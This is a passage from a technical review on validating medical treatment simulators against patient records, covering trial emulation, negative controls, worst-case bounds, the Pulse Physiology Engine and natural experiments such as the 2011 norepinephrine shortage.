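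In simulations by Boyer and colleagues, a poorly specified treatment model made the weighted estimate of squared error 4.7% too high, while the doubly robust estimate was 0.2% too high. They also assessed a model of heart disease risk using an American cohort in which some people had started statins. The unadjusted squared error was 0.069. For a population without statins, the estimate was 0.086 from the outcome model, 0.109 from weighting and 0.090 from the doubly robust method. The three estimates should agree if the models behind them are right, so Boyer and colleagues concluded that at least one model was probably wrong. A tester can run all three methods to check for the same problem.

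Boyer and colleagues left a doubly robust version of the calibration curve for future work. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) uses doubly robust outcomes to look for groups of patients in whom a model is poorly calibrated. Its definition of calibration requires the average gap between predicted risk and the outcome without treatment to be zero for every combination of the characteristics under study.

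Analysts can also generate the comparison outcomes with the g-formula. *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario* used this method to estimate how often prostate cancer would spread if no patients had surgery. Refitting an existing risk model to the simulated cohort improved its performance only marginally. According to the paper, the difference should be larger where treatment has a stronger effect, and the result also depends on how treatment affects deaths from other causes. Because the simulated outcomes come from a model, agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with observed outcomes.

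### Predictions at repeated visits

Clinicians may run a simulator again after treatment has started, which allows a check that needs no reference estimate. Suppose a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 140 asks what their risk would be on a blood pressure drug. They start the drug and their pressure falls to 130. If nothing else has changed, the simulator's new risk estimate should match its earlier prediction.

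*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can fail this check. If a model uses both the drug and the current blood pressure as inputs, and has the drug's full effect built in, it counts part of the benefit twice at the second visit, when the drug has already lowered the blood pressure. In data on 4 million British patients, such a model gave inconsistent risks over time. Using the blood pressure from before treatment fixed the problem. A simulator can pass this check and still be wrong about the size of the effect.

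### How well cohorts reproduce trials

The reference estimate is useful only if it is close to the true treatment effect. RCT-DUPLICATE tested this by comparing its matched cohorts with the trials they imitated. After seeing the results, the team grouped the 32 pairs of trials and cohorts by how closely the claims data could reproduce the trial's design.

| | All 32 | 16 closer imitations | 16 others |
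|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between effect estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreement on statistical significance, full or partial | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Cohort estimate within the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be due to chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

These figures come from trials the team selected because claims data seemed suitable for imitating them. The correlation is also sensitive to outliers, and removing one or two of them moved it to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. For two of the trials, the team registered its protocol and produced its estimate before the results were public, and both pairs agreed on all three yes-or-no measures. But one of those trials, PRONOUNCE, had a 95% interval so wide (0.59 to 2.79) that almost any estimate would have agreed with it.

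Some cohort estimates were far enough from the trial results to mislead a tester. In the heart failure trial PARADIGM-HF, the hazard ratio was 0.80, but the cohort gave 1.02. If 10% of untreated patients have the event, the trial's ratio means about 1.9 fewer events per 100 patients, and the cohort's means about 0.2 more. These estimates differ by about 2.1 points, so a simulator that predicted the trial's effect exactly would fail a comparison with the cohort that allowed a 2-point margin.

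Wang and colleagues' 2026 review of trial imitations covers 106 pairs of cohorts and trials from 49 studies and found a weaker correlation of 0.58. The correlation was 0.83 in the 62 pairs with closer imitation. The cohorts' estimates showed no clear bias on average, but in 17% of pairs the ratio of the cohort's estimate to the trial's was below 0.70 or above 1.43. Cohorts that linked several data sources agreed with trials better than those based on claims or health records alone.

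Poor imitation of the trial's design may explain much of the disagreement. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* analysed 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE pairs. According to Wang and colleagues, it identified three important differences: treatment that began in hospital, trials that made patients stop existing drugs, and effects that took a long time to appear. Treatment that began in hospital is a particular concern for simulators of sepsis care, because insurance claims do not record drugs given there. Only 2 of the 106 pairs in the review concerned intensive care. Agreement with trials of outpatient drugs is therefore weak evidence that a matched cohort can measure the effect of a vasopressor.

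When the treated group is small, the estimated effect can be far from the trial's result. In *Optimizing Clinical Trial Protocols Using EHR-Derived Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) imitated DAPA-HF, a trial of dapagliflozin for heart failure, using records of 149 treated and 8,865 untreated patients. They estimated a hazard ratio for death of 1.68 (95% interval 0.83 to 3.41), compared with 0.83 in the trial.

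Li and colleagues then used predicted effects to split the patients into two groups. The hazard ratio was 0.20 in the group they labelled as benefiting, which contained only 47 treated patients, and 6.68 in the group they labelled as harmed. They interpret this as a real difference hidden by the average. But they used deaths to choose the dividing line and then measured the effect in the same patients, so chance alone could produce a large contrast. Reproducing these two ratios would therefore not be good evidence that a simulator predicts the real effects of treatment.

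### Outcomes the drug cannot affect

A *negative control outcome* is one that the treatment cannot change but that the same confounders influence. Any apparent effect on it suggests bias. Suppose the drug in the 2,000-patient example has no effect on a certain complication, which occurs in 20% of severe patients and 5% of mild ones. The complication then occurs in 17% of treated patients and 8% of untreated patients. If severity is missing from the records, the drug appears to cause 9 extra cases per 100 patients, which reveals the confounding.

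A tester can apply the same check directly to the simulator. A simulator trained without severity data would also predict 17% with the drug and 8% without it, so the tester could tell it is wrong even without a reliable cohort for comparison.

The size of the false effect is less useful for correcting the estimate. Subtracting 9 points from the false harm of 15.6 extra deaths per 100 leaves 6.6, which is still in the wrong direction because severity affects deaths more than it affects the complication. In *Integrative Causal Machine Learning with Digital Twins*, Lei, Zhang and colleagues propose a correction that uses several negative controls. They train a simulator on one data set and use it to predict both the main outcome and the controls in another. In their simulations, the corrected estimates were close to the true effect. Any such correction assumes that the confounding of the controls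 is informative about the confounding of the main outcome.

RCT-DUPLICATE checked 35 control outcomes, including some that a drug was known to affect, and 83% gave the expected result. But the controls did not reliably identify which cohorts agreed with their trials. Five of the six unexpected results came from cohorts that agreed well with the trial, while the control for PARADIGM-HF gave the expected result even though its cohort did not show the drug's benefit. Passing a negative control check is therefore only modest support for a reference estimate.

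### How much hidden bias would change the verdict

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change a conclusion. One common measure is the *E-value*. For an apparent risk ratio *RR* above 1, it is:

E = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

A single unrecorded factor could explain away the whole association only if it had a risk ratio of at least this size with both the treatment and the outcome, or if a stronger link with one made up for a weaker link with the other. For ratios below 1, the analyst uses 1 / *RR*. Murray and colleagues gave a measure of this kind, 1.46, for the vasopressin study OVISS.

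When the example's records lack severity, the apparent risk ratio is 33.6 / 18.0, or 1.87, and the E-value is 3.1. Severe disease is four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and it makes death five times as likely. Both ratios exceed 3.1, and severity is strong enough to explain the apparent harm and hide a real benefit. An E-value is informative only alongside a medical judgement about how strong the missing factors could be.

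The tester needs to know how much bias in the reference would change whether the simulator passes. Suppose the measured error is 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 1.5. The simulator passes under a 2-point margin, but a bias of slightly more than half a point could push the interval past that margin. To judge whether such a bias is plausible, the tester can repeat the analysis leaving out one recorded confounder at a time. If omitting lactate moves the estimate by a full point, an unrecorded factor of similar importance would be enough to reverse the result. Worst-case bounds avoid guessing how strong the missing factor is.

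The choice of method also affects the result. Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024), in *Making predictions under interventions*, used several methods to predict how much lower blood pressure would reduce the risk of heart disease in a New Zealand cohort. The median risk was 4.9%. With lower blood pressure, the predicted risk ranged from 3.2% to 4.5% depending on the causal method, so the largest estimated reduction was about four times the smallest. A tester should register one method as the main analysis and report how the conclusion changes under the others.

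### Using trial subgroups to reject a cohort

A trial may cover only some of the patients a simulator is meant for. Hussain, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation*, use the patients whom the trial does cover to decide which observational estimates to trust for the rest. For each subgroup that appears in both sources, they calculate:

T = (cohort estimate − trial estimate) / √(SE² of cohort + SE² of trial)

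With one subgroup, the test rejects the cohort if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With several subgroups, T must be further from zero for the test to reject the cohort, to avoid rejecting good cohorts by chance.

Suppose a trial in patients under 75 found 6 fewer deaths per 100 with the drug, with a standard error of 2. A cohort not adjusted for severity shows 15.6 extra deaths per 100 among patients of the same age, with a standard error of 1.9. T is 7.8, so the tester rejects the cohort as a reference for patients over 75 as well. With the same standard errors, however, the test would detect a bias of 3 deaths per 100 only about one time in five.

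Because biased cohorts can survive the test, Hussain and colleagues report an interval that covers the confidence intervals of all the remaining cohorts. They prove that with enough data this interval is reliable, provided that at least one of the original cohorts gives correct estimates for patients both in the trial and outside it. The trial cannot confirm that a cohort's estimates are correct for patients outside it. A cohort might record every important confounder for younger patients but miss frailty, which matters more in older ones. The test can also reject a cohort that would be a good reference for older patients, if its younger patients differ from the trial's in some unrecorded way that changes how well the drug works.

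## Rejecting a simulator when important causes are unrecorded

When records lack an important confounder, a matched cohort can contain the same error as the simulator under test. Worst-case bounds avoid this problem because they assume nothing about why clinicians treated some patients and not others. They can prove that some simulators are wrong, although no analysis of records alone can certify a simulator.

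### Filling the gaps with the best and worst cases

Suppose a tester wants to know how many of the 2,000 patients in the example would die if all of them took the drug. Of the 1,000 who took it, 336 died. The other 1,000 might all have survived on it, or might all have died. The total is therefore between 336 and 1,336 deaths, or 16.8% to 66.8%. In general:

lower limit = share treated × death rate among the treated

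upper limit = lower limit + share not treated

The two limits differ only in the assumption made about the untreated patients, so the width of the range equals the share of patients who did not get the treatment. Here that is 50 percentage points, and adding more patients with the same pattern would not narrow the range.

The economist Charles Manski published these bounds in 1990. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that they work for any outcome with a known minimum and maximum. If an outcome has no limits, the missing values could be anything, so the data rule nothing out.

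A simulator that predicts a 12% death rate with everyone on the drug must be wrong, whatever the records omit, because that rate means 240 deaths and 336 of these patients have already died on the drug. The faulty simulator from the first section predicts 33.6%, which is well inside the range, so the range does not rule it out.

If the hospital recorded severity, the tester can calculate the bounds for each group separately:

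| Group | Deaths if all took the drug | Deaths if none took it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe (80% treated) | 32.0–52.0% | 10.0–90.0% |
| Mild (20% treated) | 1.6–81.6% | 8.0–28.0% |
| All (50% treated) | 16.8–66.8% | 9.0–59.0% |

The faulty simulator predicts 33.6% with the drug and 18.0% without it for everyone, yet it passes in every row. A second simulator also ignores severity but predicts the correct averages, 24% with the drug and 30% without it. It is correctly rejected twice, because 24% is too low for severe patients on the drug (the true figure is 40%) and 30% is too high for mild patients without it (the true figure is 10%). But the second simulator has the drug's average effect exactly right, while the faulty one has its direction wrong. A tester therefore should not rank simulators by their number of rejections.

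### Extending the bounds to a sequence of treatments

Clinicians in intensive care revise treatment every few hours, so few patients receive any particular sequence from start to finish, which makes Manski's bounds very wide. Cornish and colleagues narrow them by looking at patients whose condition partway through makes the sequence likely. For example, a patient whose blood pressure is still low after an hour on a vasopressor will probably stay on it.

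Working out who belongs in such a group is difficult. Suppose 1,000 patients are in shock, and the tester wants the death rate under two hours of vasopressor among those whose pressure would still be low after the first hour on the drug. In the first hour, 900 patients get the drug, and 400 of them still have low pressure afterwards. Of these, 380 get the drug for a second hour, and 152 of the 380 die. The other 100 patients didn't get the drug in the first hour, so nobody knows what their pressure would have been on it.

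If none of those 100 belong in the group, it has 400 members, and the outcome under the full sequence is missing for 20 of them. The death rate is then between 152 and 172 out of 400, or 38% to 43%. If all 100 belong, the group has 500 members and 120 missing outcomes, which gives a range of 30.4% to 54.4%. This range contains the range for any smaller number of the 100, so the tester can include all of them and be sure that the true rate lies within the result.

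The same reasoning works for longer sequences:

1. Follow each patient's record until their treatment departs from the sequence.
2. Keep the patient if everything recorded up to that point fits the description of the group.
3. Use the real outcome for patients who completed the sequence. For the rest, use the lowest possible value to get the lower limit and the highest possible value to get the upper limit.
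4. Average over all the patients kept.

The width, as a fraction of the outcome's possible range, is the share of these patients who departed from the sequence. In the example it is 120 out of 500, or 24 percentage points. If 50 of the other 500 patients, whose pressure recovered, also stayed on the drug, then 430 of the original 1,000 completed the sequence, and Manski's bounds for all patients would be 57 points wide. The two ranges describe different groups, but either can show that a simulator is wrong.

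Cornish and colleagues prove that nobody can tighten these bounds without further assumptions. They also show that, for a continuous measurement, the method generally gives useful results only for a range, such as "pressure below 65", and not for an exact value. Almost no patient who completed the sequence will have had exactly that value, but every patient who departed from it might have had that value if they had completed it.

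### Turning the bounds into a test

Real data are a sample, so a simulated average slightly outside the bounds could be due to chance. Cornish and colleagues set aside a small part of the records for choosing what to compare. They run the simulator from the remaining patients' starting records, using each record at most once per treatment sequence, and keep the runs that fit the group's description. They reject the simulator only if its average lies outside the bounds by more than the combined margins of error.

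For a group of *n* patients or runs, their main method sets each margin at:

margin = range of the outcome × √(ln(2/α) / 2*n*)

Here α is the accepted chance of a false rejection. The formula, Hoeffding's inequality, is valid for any sample size, but its margins are wide. With 2,000 patients, 2,000 simulated courses and α = 5%, each margin is 3.0 percentage points. For the simulator that predicts 12%, the prediction could be as high as 15.0% and the lower limit as low as 13.8%, so the test does not reject it. About 3,200 patients would be enough to reject it. With the usual approximate margins, about 1.4 and 1.6 points, 2,000 patients would be enough.

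A tester who makes many comparisons also has to allow for false alarms. At a 5% level, 1,442 tests of a correct simulator could produce about 72 rejections by chance. Cornish and colleagues use Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 1,442, the next smallest with 0.05 / 1,441 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false rejection at or below 5%, but it requires wider margins. With 1,000 patients, the first comparison needs a margin of 7.4% of the outcome's range instead of 4.3%.

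### The Pulse Physiology Engine

Cornish and colleagues applied the test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source mechanistic simulator of the human body used in medical education and research. Pulse's developers had checked it against published values and expert opinion. Cornish and colleagues compared it with the records of 11,677 patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, an archive from a Boston hospital covering 2001 to 2012. They used 583 patients to choose the comparisons and the other 11,094 to test them.

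The test covered the first four hours in intensive care. At each hour, a patient's treatment fell into one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The team grouped patients by sex, age and whether the measurement of interest was above or below its median at each hour. To avoid absurd worst cases, they replaced values outside the 20th to 80th percentiles of similar patients with the nearest limit. This gave 721 comparisons and 1,442 hypotheses, because each comparison produced one hypothesis that the simulated average was not too low and another that it was not too high. The team ran 26,115 simulations.

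The test rejected 85 hypotheses. The team repeated it with Manski's original bounds, which ignore how patients were doing after treatment began:

| Measurement | Rejected with the new bounds | Rejected with Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |
| Calcium | 5 of 88 | 0 of 46 |
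| Glucose | 5 of 96 | 1 of 46 |
| Arterial carbon dioxide | 3 of 70 | 0 of 46 |
| Bicarbonate | 2 of 90 | 1 of 46 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 of 154 | 0 of 46 |

An average cannot be both too low and too high, so at most half the hypotheses for any measurement can fail. The 24 rejections for chloride therefore mean that Pulse failed about half of the 47 chloride comparisons. Its predictions were consistently too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose.

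Manski's bounds produced 22 rejections out of 690 (3.2%), including one for arterial oxygen. The new bounds produced a higher rejection rate overall (5.9%), but chloride and potassium account for more than half of the additional rejections. For skin temperature, Manski's bounds produced the higher rate.

When the team replaced Hoeffding's margins with approximate ones from the bootstrap, which resamples the patients many times, the number of rejections rose from 85 to 281. Pulse then failed every comparison for chloride, calcium and skin temperature.

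These results show that Pulse's predictions under particular treatments were wrong for these patients, but not that it gets the effects of fluids or vasopressors wrong. The version tested lets a user set a patient's starting heart rate, breathing rate, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure, but gives everyone the same default starting values for other measurements. Only 2 of the 560 hypotheses about the four measurements a user can set failed, compared with 83 of the 882 about the rest, which suggests that many of the errors come from the default starting values. A simulator that starts everyone's chloride too low could still correctly predict how much a litre of fluid changes it.

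The test also had little power for the treatments that matter most in septic shock. Patients received no vasopressor in 86% of the recorded hours, so most vasopressor sequences had few patients and wide bounds.

### When direct comparison misleads

The subset approach, which compares predictions directly with the outcomes of patients who received the treatment, can mislead here too. Cornish and colleagues plotted average simulated and observed bicarbonate for two combinations of patients and treatments. The test rejected Pulse's prediction at the first hour for the combination whose averages were closer together, but at none of the four hours for the combination whose averages were further apart. For glucose, the simulated and observed values looked almost equally close in two comparisons, but the test rejected the prediction in only one.

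The difference depends on how many patients received the treatment. In the 2,000-patient example, suppose a simulator predicts that 30% of patients will die on the drug, whatever their severity. That is 10 points below the observed rate for treated severe patients and 22 points above the rate for treated mild patients. Only the smaller gap proves the simulator wrong. Four-fifths of severe patients took the drug, so even if all the others would have survived on it, the death rate for the whole group would be 32%, above the predicted 30%. Only a fifth of mild patients took it, so deaths among the rest, had they been treated, could account for the larger gap.

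### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

The statistician William Cochran helped to propose a worst-case approach to missing survey answers in 1954 and later judged the resulting bounds too wide to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly notes that worst-case bounds on treatment effects often include zero. They always include zero when there are two treatments and no further assumptions. In the 2,000-patient example, the drug's effect could be anything from 42.2 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 57.8 more. Worst-case bounds therefore can't show that a simulator has the direction of an effect wrong, which is the error that matters most here.

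Manski replies that stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions. He recommends starting with what the data show under the weakest assumptions, because people who disagree about stronger assumptions can still agree on those results. This is a good argument for using the bounds to reject a simulator. If a simulator disagrees with a matched cohort, its developer can blame unmeasured confounding in the cohort. The developer can't use that defence against worst-case bounds, because they already allow for any amount of unmeasured confounding. Even wide bounds can reject a simulator. Some of the Pulse rejections came from comparisons in which only about 30% of patients had completed the treatment sequence.

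The objection is much stronger for long treatments and outcomes such as death. If only 8% of patients complete a 24-hour strategy, as in the earlier example of hourly departures, the bounds on the death rate are 92 percentage points wide. For the vasopressor protocol, the test would detect only an extreme error.

A rejection still depends on assumptions. The patients studied must be a fair sample of the patients the simulator is meant for, and a rejection based on records from 2001 to 2012 may not apply to patients today. The simulated treatment must also match the real one. Cornish and colleagues gave Pulse the median dose in each category, but the highest vasopressor category has no upper limit, so some patients received much more than their simulated counterparts.

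Passing the test only weakly supports a simulator. The faulty simulator passes for all patients and for both severity groups, and would pass with any number of patients. Other simulators may pass because the groups are small and the margins wide. A developer who reports a pass should therefore also report which predictions would have failed, so that readers can judge what the test achieved. For example, the developer could write, "The simulator passed, as would any prediction between 16.8% and 66.8%."

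### Narrowing the bounds by limiting the confounding

Worst-case bounds allow for every untreated patient dying had they taken the drug, which is rarely believable. A tester can narrow the bounds by assuming a limit, Λ, on how different the treated and untreated patients could be. Among patients with the same record, death on the drug and survival on it may each be at most Λ times as common in one group as in the other. Setting Λ to 1 assumes no unmeasured confounding. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023), removing the limit gives Manski's bounds.

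Suppose the example's records lack severity and the tester sets Λ at 2. Of the treated patients, 33.6% died and 66.4% survived. If the untreated patients had taken the drug, their death rate would have been at least half of 33.6%, or 16.8%. Their survival rate would have been at least half of 66.4%, or 33.2%, so at most 66.8% would have died. Averaging each limit with the 33.6% among treated patients gives a range of 25.2% to 50.2%. The table shows the death rate if everyone took the drug under different limits:

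| Λ | Severity recorded | Severity not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 20.4–30.2% | 25.2–50.2% |
| 3 | 19.2–34.4% | 22.4–55.7% |
| No limit | 16.8–66.8% | 16.8–66.8% |

With severity recorded and Λ at 2, the test rejects the faulty simulator's 33.6% and keeps the correct 24%. The rejection holds until Λ reaches about 2.8, so moderate further confounding would not overturn it. If severity is unrecorded, the test at the same limit rejects the correct 24% and keeps the faulty 33.6%. A limit of 2 is too strict in this case because the treated patients' death rate was 2.3 times the 14.4% that the untreated patients would have had on the drug.

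The data do not show which value of Λ is right. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026) recommends reporting results across a range of values. It also cites work showing that such bounds can be wider than necessary, because Λ must allow for the most extreme departure even if it affects very few patients. A tester can state the largest Λ at which the rejection still holds and ask clinicians whether stronger confounding is plausible.

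*Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (Tan, 2023) sets a separate limit on unmeasured confounding for each decision in a sequence of treatments. This is useful when clinicians rely more on unrecorded impressions at some points, such as when they first see a patient, than at others. The adjustments for successive decisions multiply, so even modest limits can give a wide range of possible results after many hours.

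With a mechanistic simulator, researchers can instead limit how far real patients may depart from its equations. *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins* (Cao, 2026) does this for patients who almost never receive a treatment. If the equations are exactly right and the data determine their parameters, the range of possible answers shrinks to a single value. As larger departures are allowed, the range widens towards the worst-case bounds. Cao tested the method on simulated patients who stopped taking a weight-loss drug. The data rejected the exact equations in every repetition, and the range contained the true answer for every size of departure that the data had not ruled out. But the method assumes no unmeasured confounding, so although it helps when certain kinds of patients are missing from the treated group, it does not help when important causes are unrecorded.

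## Using natural experiments

In a natural experiment, something outside the patients' condition changes who gets the treatment. For example, if a factory closes and a hospital runs short of a drug, some patients who would have received it a month earlier go without it. If nothing else changed at the same time, any change in deaths must come from the missing drug. A natural experiment can therefore do better than matching and weighting, which can adjust only for what the records contain, and worst-case bounds, which cannot show whether a treatment helps or harms.

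Norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor for septic shock, raises blood pressure, but models trained on patient records often fail to learn this. When Lyu and colleagues added a norepinephrine order to the records of patients with low pressure, TWICE's predicted chance of an adequate next reading fell by 1.4 percentage points. With a standard method that adjusts for each patient's recorded history, it fell by 14.7 points. Lyu and colleagues attribute such errors to confounding and suggest anchoring models to trials, natural experiments and pharmacology.

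### A shortage in the 2,000-patient example

Suppose a drug shortage cuts the share of severe patients who get the drug from 80% to 40%, while the share of mild patients who get it stays at 20%. The hospital sees the same mix of 2,000 patients before and during the shortage.

| | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Severe patients on the drug | 800 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Mild patients on the drug | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
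| Deaths among severe patients | 420 | 460 |
| Deaths among mild patients | 96 | 96 |
| Overall death rate | 25.8% | 27.8% |
| Faulty simulator's prediction | 25.8% | 22.7% |

The share of patients on the drug falls from 50% to 30%, so 400 patients lose it, and 40 more patients die. The drug's effect in those who lost it is:

change in death rate / change in share treated = (27.8% − 25.8%) / (30% − 50%) = −10 points

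The drug would therefore have prevented 10 deaths per 100 of these patients. The calculation doesn't require severity data. A direct comparison of treated with untreated patients still makes the drug look harmful, because 29.3% of treated patients die during the shortage, compared with 27.1% of untreated patients.

With 30% of patients treated, the faulty simulator's risks of 33.6% with the drug and 18.0% without it give an overall death rate of 0.3 × 33.6% + 0.7 × 18.0% = 22.7%. The simulator, which passed at 20 hospitals with identical prescribing, therefore predicts that the death rate will fall by 3.1 percentage points, but it rises by 2.0.

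### Running the simulator on the affected patients

The benefit here is 10 points, higher than the population average of 6, because everyone who lost the drug had severe disease, and the drug helps severe patients most. Patients whose treatment depends on the outside event, 400 in this example, are called *compliers*. Another 600 patients would get the drug with or without a shortage, and 1,000 would not get it either way, so the shortage provides no information about the drug's effect in either group.

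Nobody can pick out the compliers individually, because a severe patient who goes without the drug during the shortage might have gone without it anyway. But the tester can work out what kinds of patients they are and run the simulator on the same mix:

1. For each recorded type of patient, calculate how far the treatment rate fell. This step uses no outcomes, so the tester can finish it before seeing any results.
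2. Give each type a weight: (share of patients of that type × fall in their treatment rate) / overall fall in the treatment rate.
3. Run the simulator with and without the drug for each type, and average the predicted effects using these weights.
4. Compare the average with the effect estimated from the natural experiment.

In the example, the weight is 0.5 × 40 / 20 = 1 for severe patients and 0 for mild ones, so a correct simulator predicts a benefit of 10 points. If the shortage had also halved treatment of mild patients, from 20% to 10%, the weights would be 0.8 and 0.2, and the expected benefit would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points.

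A simulator that ignores severity but gets the average effect right predicts a 6-point benefit for everyone. It would fail this test with a 2-point margin. A hospital therefore should not use it to plan for a shortage, although the result doesn't disprove a claim about all 2,000 patients.

The weights can miss differences among patients of the same type. If clinicians ration the drug by withholding it from the severe patients they think will benefit least, the natural experiment will show a smaller benefit than severe patients would get on average.

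### How few patients change treatment

Only a fifth of the patients in the example changed treatment, which makes the estimate imprecise. With 2,000 patients in each period, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in deaths runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points. Dividing by the 20-point change in treatment to get the drug's effect makes the interval five times as wide, running from 24 deaths prevented to 4 caused per 100 patients treated. The data rule out the faulty simulator, because its predicted 3.1-point fall in deaths is well outside the first interval, but they don't establish that the drug helps. Measuring the drug's effect to within 2 points would take about 94,000 patients in each period.

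A tester can recover some precision by studying only the patients whose treatment changed most. If the hospital recorded severity, analyzing only the severe patients reduces the standard error from 7.0 points to 5.5.

The table lists four kinds of natural experiment. Each estimate is a difference in outcomes divided by the corresponding difference in the share of patients treated.

| Source of change | What varies | Differences to compare | Key assumption | Checks | Whom the effect describes |
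|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage or policy change | Supply or rules, from a known date | Change at affected hospitals minus change at unaffected ones | Both groups would otherwise have changed equally | Earlier trends; patient mix; outcomes where treatment did not change | Patients who lost or gained the treatment |
| Eligibility threshold | The side of a cut-off on which a measurement falls | Jump at the cut-off | Nothing else changes abruptly there | Bunching on one side; patient characteristics on both sides | Patients near the cut-off whose treatment depended on it |
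| Prescriber preference | Which clinician a patient happens to see | Difference between clinicians' patients | Clinicians see similar patients and differ only in using this treatment | Patient characteristics; strength of the link to treatment | Patients whom some clinicians would treat and others would not |
| Staggered adoption | When each hospital adopts a guideline | Change at adopters minus change at hospitals yet to adopt | Both groups would otherwise have changed equally | Trends before adoption | Patients whose care the guideline changed |

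Dividing by the change in treatment adds an assumption, called *monotonicity*, that the event never pushes some patients towards the treatment and others away from it.

### Shortages and policy changes

A simple before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the shortage with the effects of everything else that changed at the time. Suppose an influenza outbreak adds 1 percentage point to the death rate at every hospital. The death rate at the hospital in the example then rises by 3.0 points, from 25.8% to 28.8%, and the drug's apparent benefit grows from 10 to 15 points.

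A *difference-in-differences* analysis uses hospitals that kept their supply to remove the shared change:

effect of the shortage = (change at affected hospitals) − (change at unaffected hospitals)

Deaths at the unaffected hospitals rise by 1.0 point, leaving a rise of 2.0 points due to the shortage. Dividing this by the change in treatment again gives a benefit of 10 points. The same calculation works for a policy change, such as an insurer's decision to stop paying for a drug on a set date.

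The key assumption, *parallel trends*, is that deaths at both groups of hospitals would have changed equally without the shortage. The tester can check whether deaths changed equally in earlier years, and can repeat the analysis using a date when no shortage began, which should show no effect. The tester can also look at patients whose treatment stayed the same. In the example, patients with mild illness received the drug at the same rate as before, so a rise in their deaths would suggest another cause.

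Comparing affected hospitals with unaffected ones cannot correct for other changes that come with the shortage. If pharmacists spend hours finding substitutes and every drug arrives late, deaths may rise for reasons that have little to do with the missing drug.

### The 2011 norepinephrine shortage

In 2011, many American hospitals ran short of norepinephrine. *Association Between US Norepinephrine Shortage and Mortality Among Patients With Septic Shock* (Vail, Gershengorn and colleagues, JAMA, 2017) studied 27,835 adults treated at 26 hospitals between July 2008 and June 2013. The study counted a hospital as short of the drug in any quarter of 2011 when the hospital's use of it fell more than 20% below the usual level. It compared patients admitted in those quarters with those admitted in quarters of normal use.

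| | Normal use | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given norepinephrine | 77.0% | 55.7% at the lowest point |
| Patients given phenylephrine, the most common substitute | 36.2% | 54.4% at the highest point |
| Deaths in hospital | 9,283 of 25,874 (35.9%) | 777 of 1,961 (39.6%) |

The death rate was 3.7 percentage points higher during the shortage, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.0. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of death were 1.15 times as high (1.01 to 1.30).

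Dividing 3.7 by the 21.3-point fall in norepinephrine use gives about 17 extra deaths per 100 patients who lost the drug. This figure is rough because the fall is for the worst quarter across all 26 hospitals, while the deaths are for all shortage quarters. Still, it would be a very large effect for replacing one vasopressor with another, so the shortage may also have harmed patients in other ways. According to Infection Control Today's *Shortage of Drug to Treat Low Blood Pressure from Septic Shock*, Vail and colleagues raised several possibilities, including late treatment, clinicians' unfamiliarity with the doses of substitutes, and the lack of a pharmacist dedicated to managing the shortage.

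The choice of patients also matters. MDedge reports that the study included only people who received vasopressors for at least two days and left out those who died on the first day of treatment. If the shortage delayed treatment and more patients died on the first day, the study would have missed those deaths. It also missed deaths after patients left hospital.

A fair test on this event would require a simulator frozen before 2011. The tester would supply the patients' starting records and the share of each type of patient who received each vasopressor, but no outcomes. The simulator would have to predict a rise of about 3.7 percentage points in the hospital death rate among simulated patients who met the study's entry rules. A simulator that combines all vasopressors into a single dose, as the AI Clinician does, cannot represent a switch from norepinephrine to phenylephrine.

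Even a simulator that predicted exactly 3.7 could not pass under a 2-point margin, because the confidence interval extends more than 2 points on either side. A prediction of no change would also be inconclusive, since the simulator would clearly fail only if it predicted a fall of more than 0.5 points or a rise of more than 8. As a test of the drug's effect, this event could therefore show that a simulator had the direction badly wrong, but not that it had the size moderately wrong.

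### Eligibility thresholds

Many guidelines offer a treatment when a measurement crosses a set value. Patients just on either side of the threshold have almost the same condition, and random variation in the measurement largely decides which side they fall on. A *regression discontinuity* analysis compares them by fitting a line to the outcomes on each side and measuring the gap where the lines meet the threshold:

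average outcome at *Z* = β₀ + β₁(*Z* − *c*) + β₂*D* + β₃*D*(*Z* − *c*)

Here *Z* is the measurement, *c* is the threshold, and *D* is 1 for patients on the eligible side and 0 for the rest. The gap, β₂, is the effect of being eligible. Dividing it by the jump in the share of patients treated gives the effect of the treatment in compliers.

The method doesn't need a list of confounders, because any factor that changes smoothly across the threshold is balanced there. It fails if clinicians alter measurements so that their patients qualify, so the tester should check for an unusual number of values just on the eligible side. Patients just above and just below the threshold should also be similar in age, sex and other characteristics. If a second treatment starts at the same threshold, the analysis can't separate the effects of the two. Calonico, Jawadekar and colleagues published a detailed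 checklist for these studies in the BMJ.

### The CD4-count threshold in South Africa

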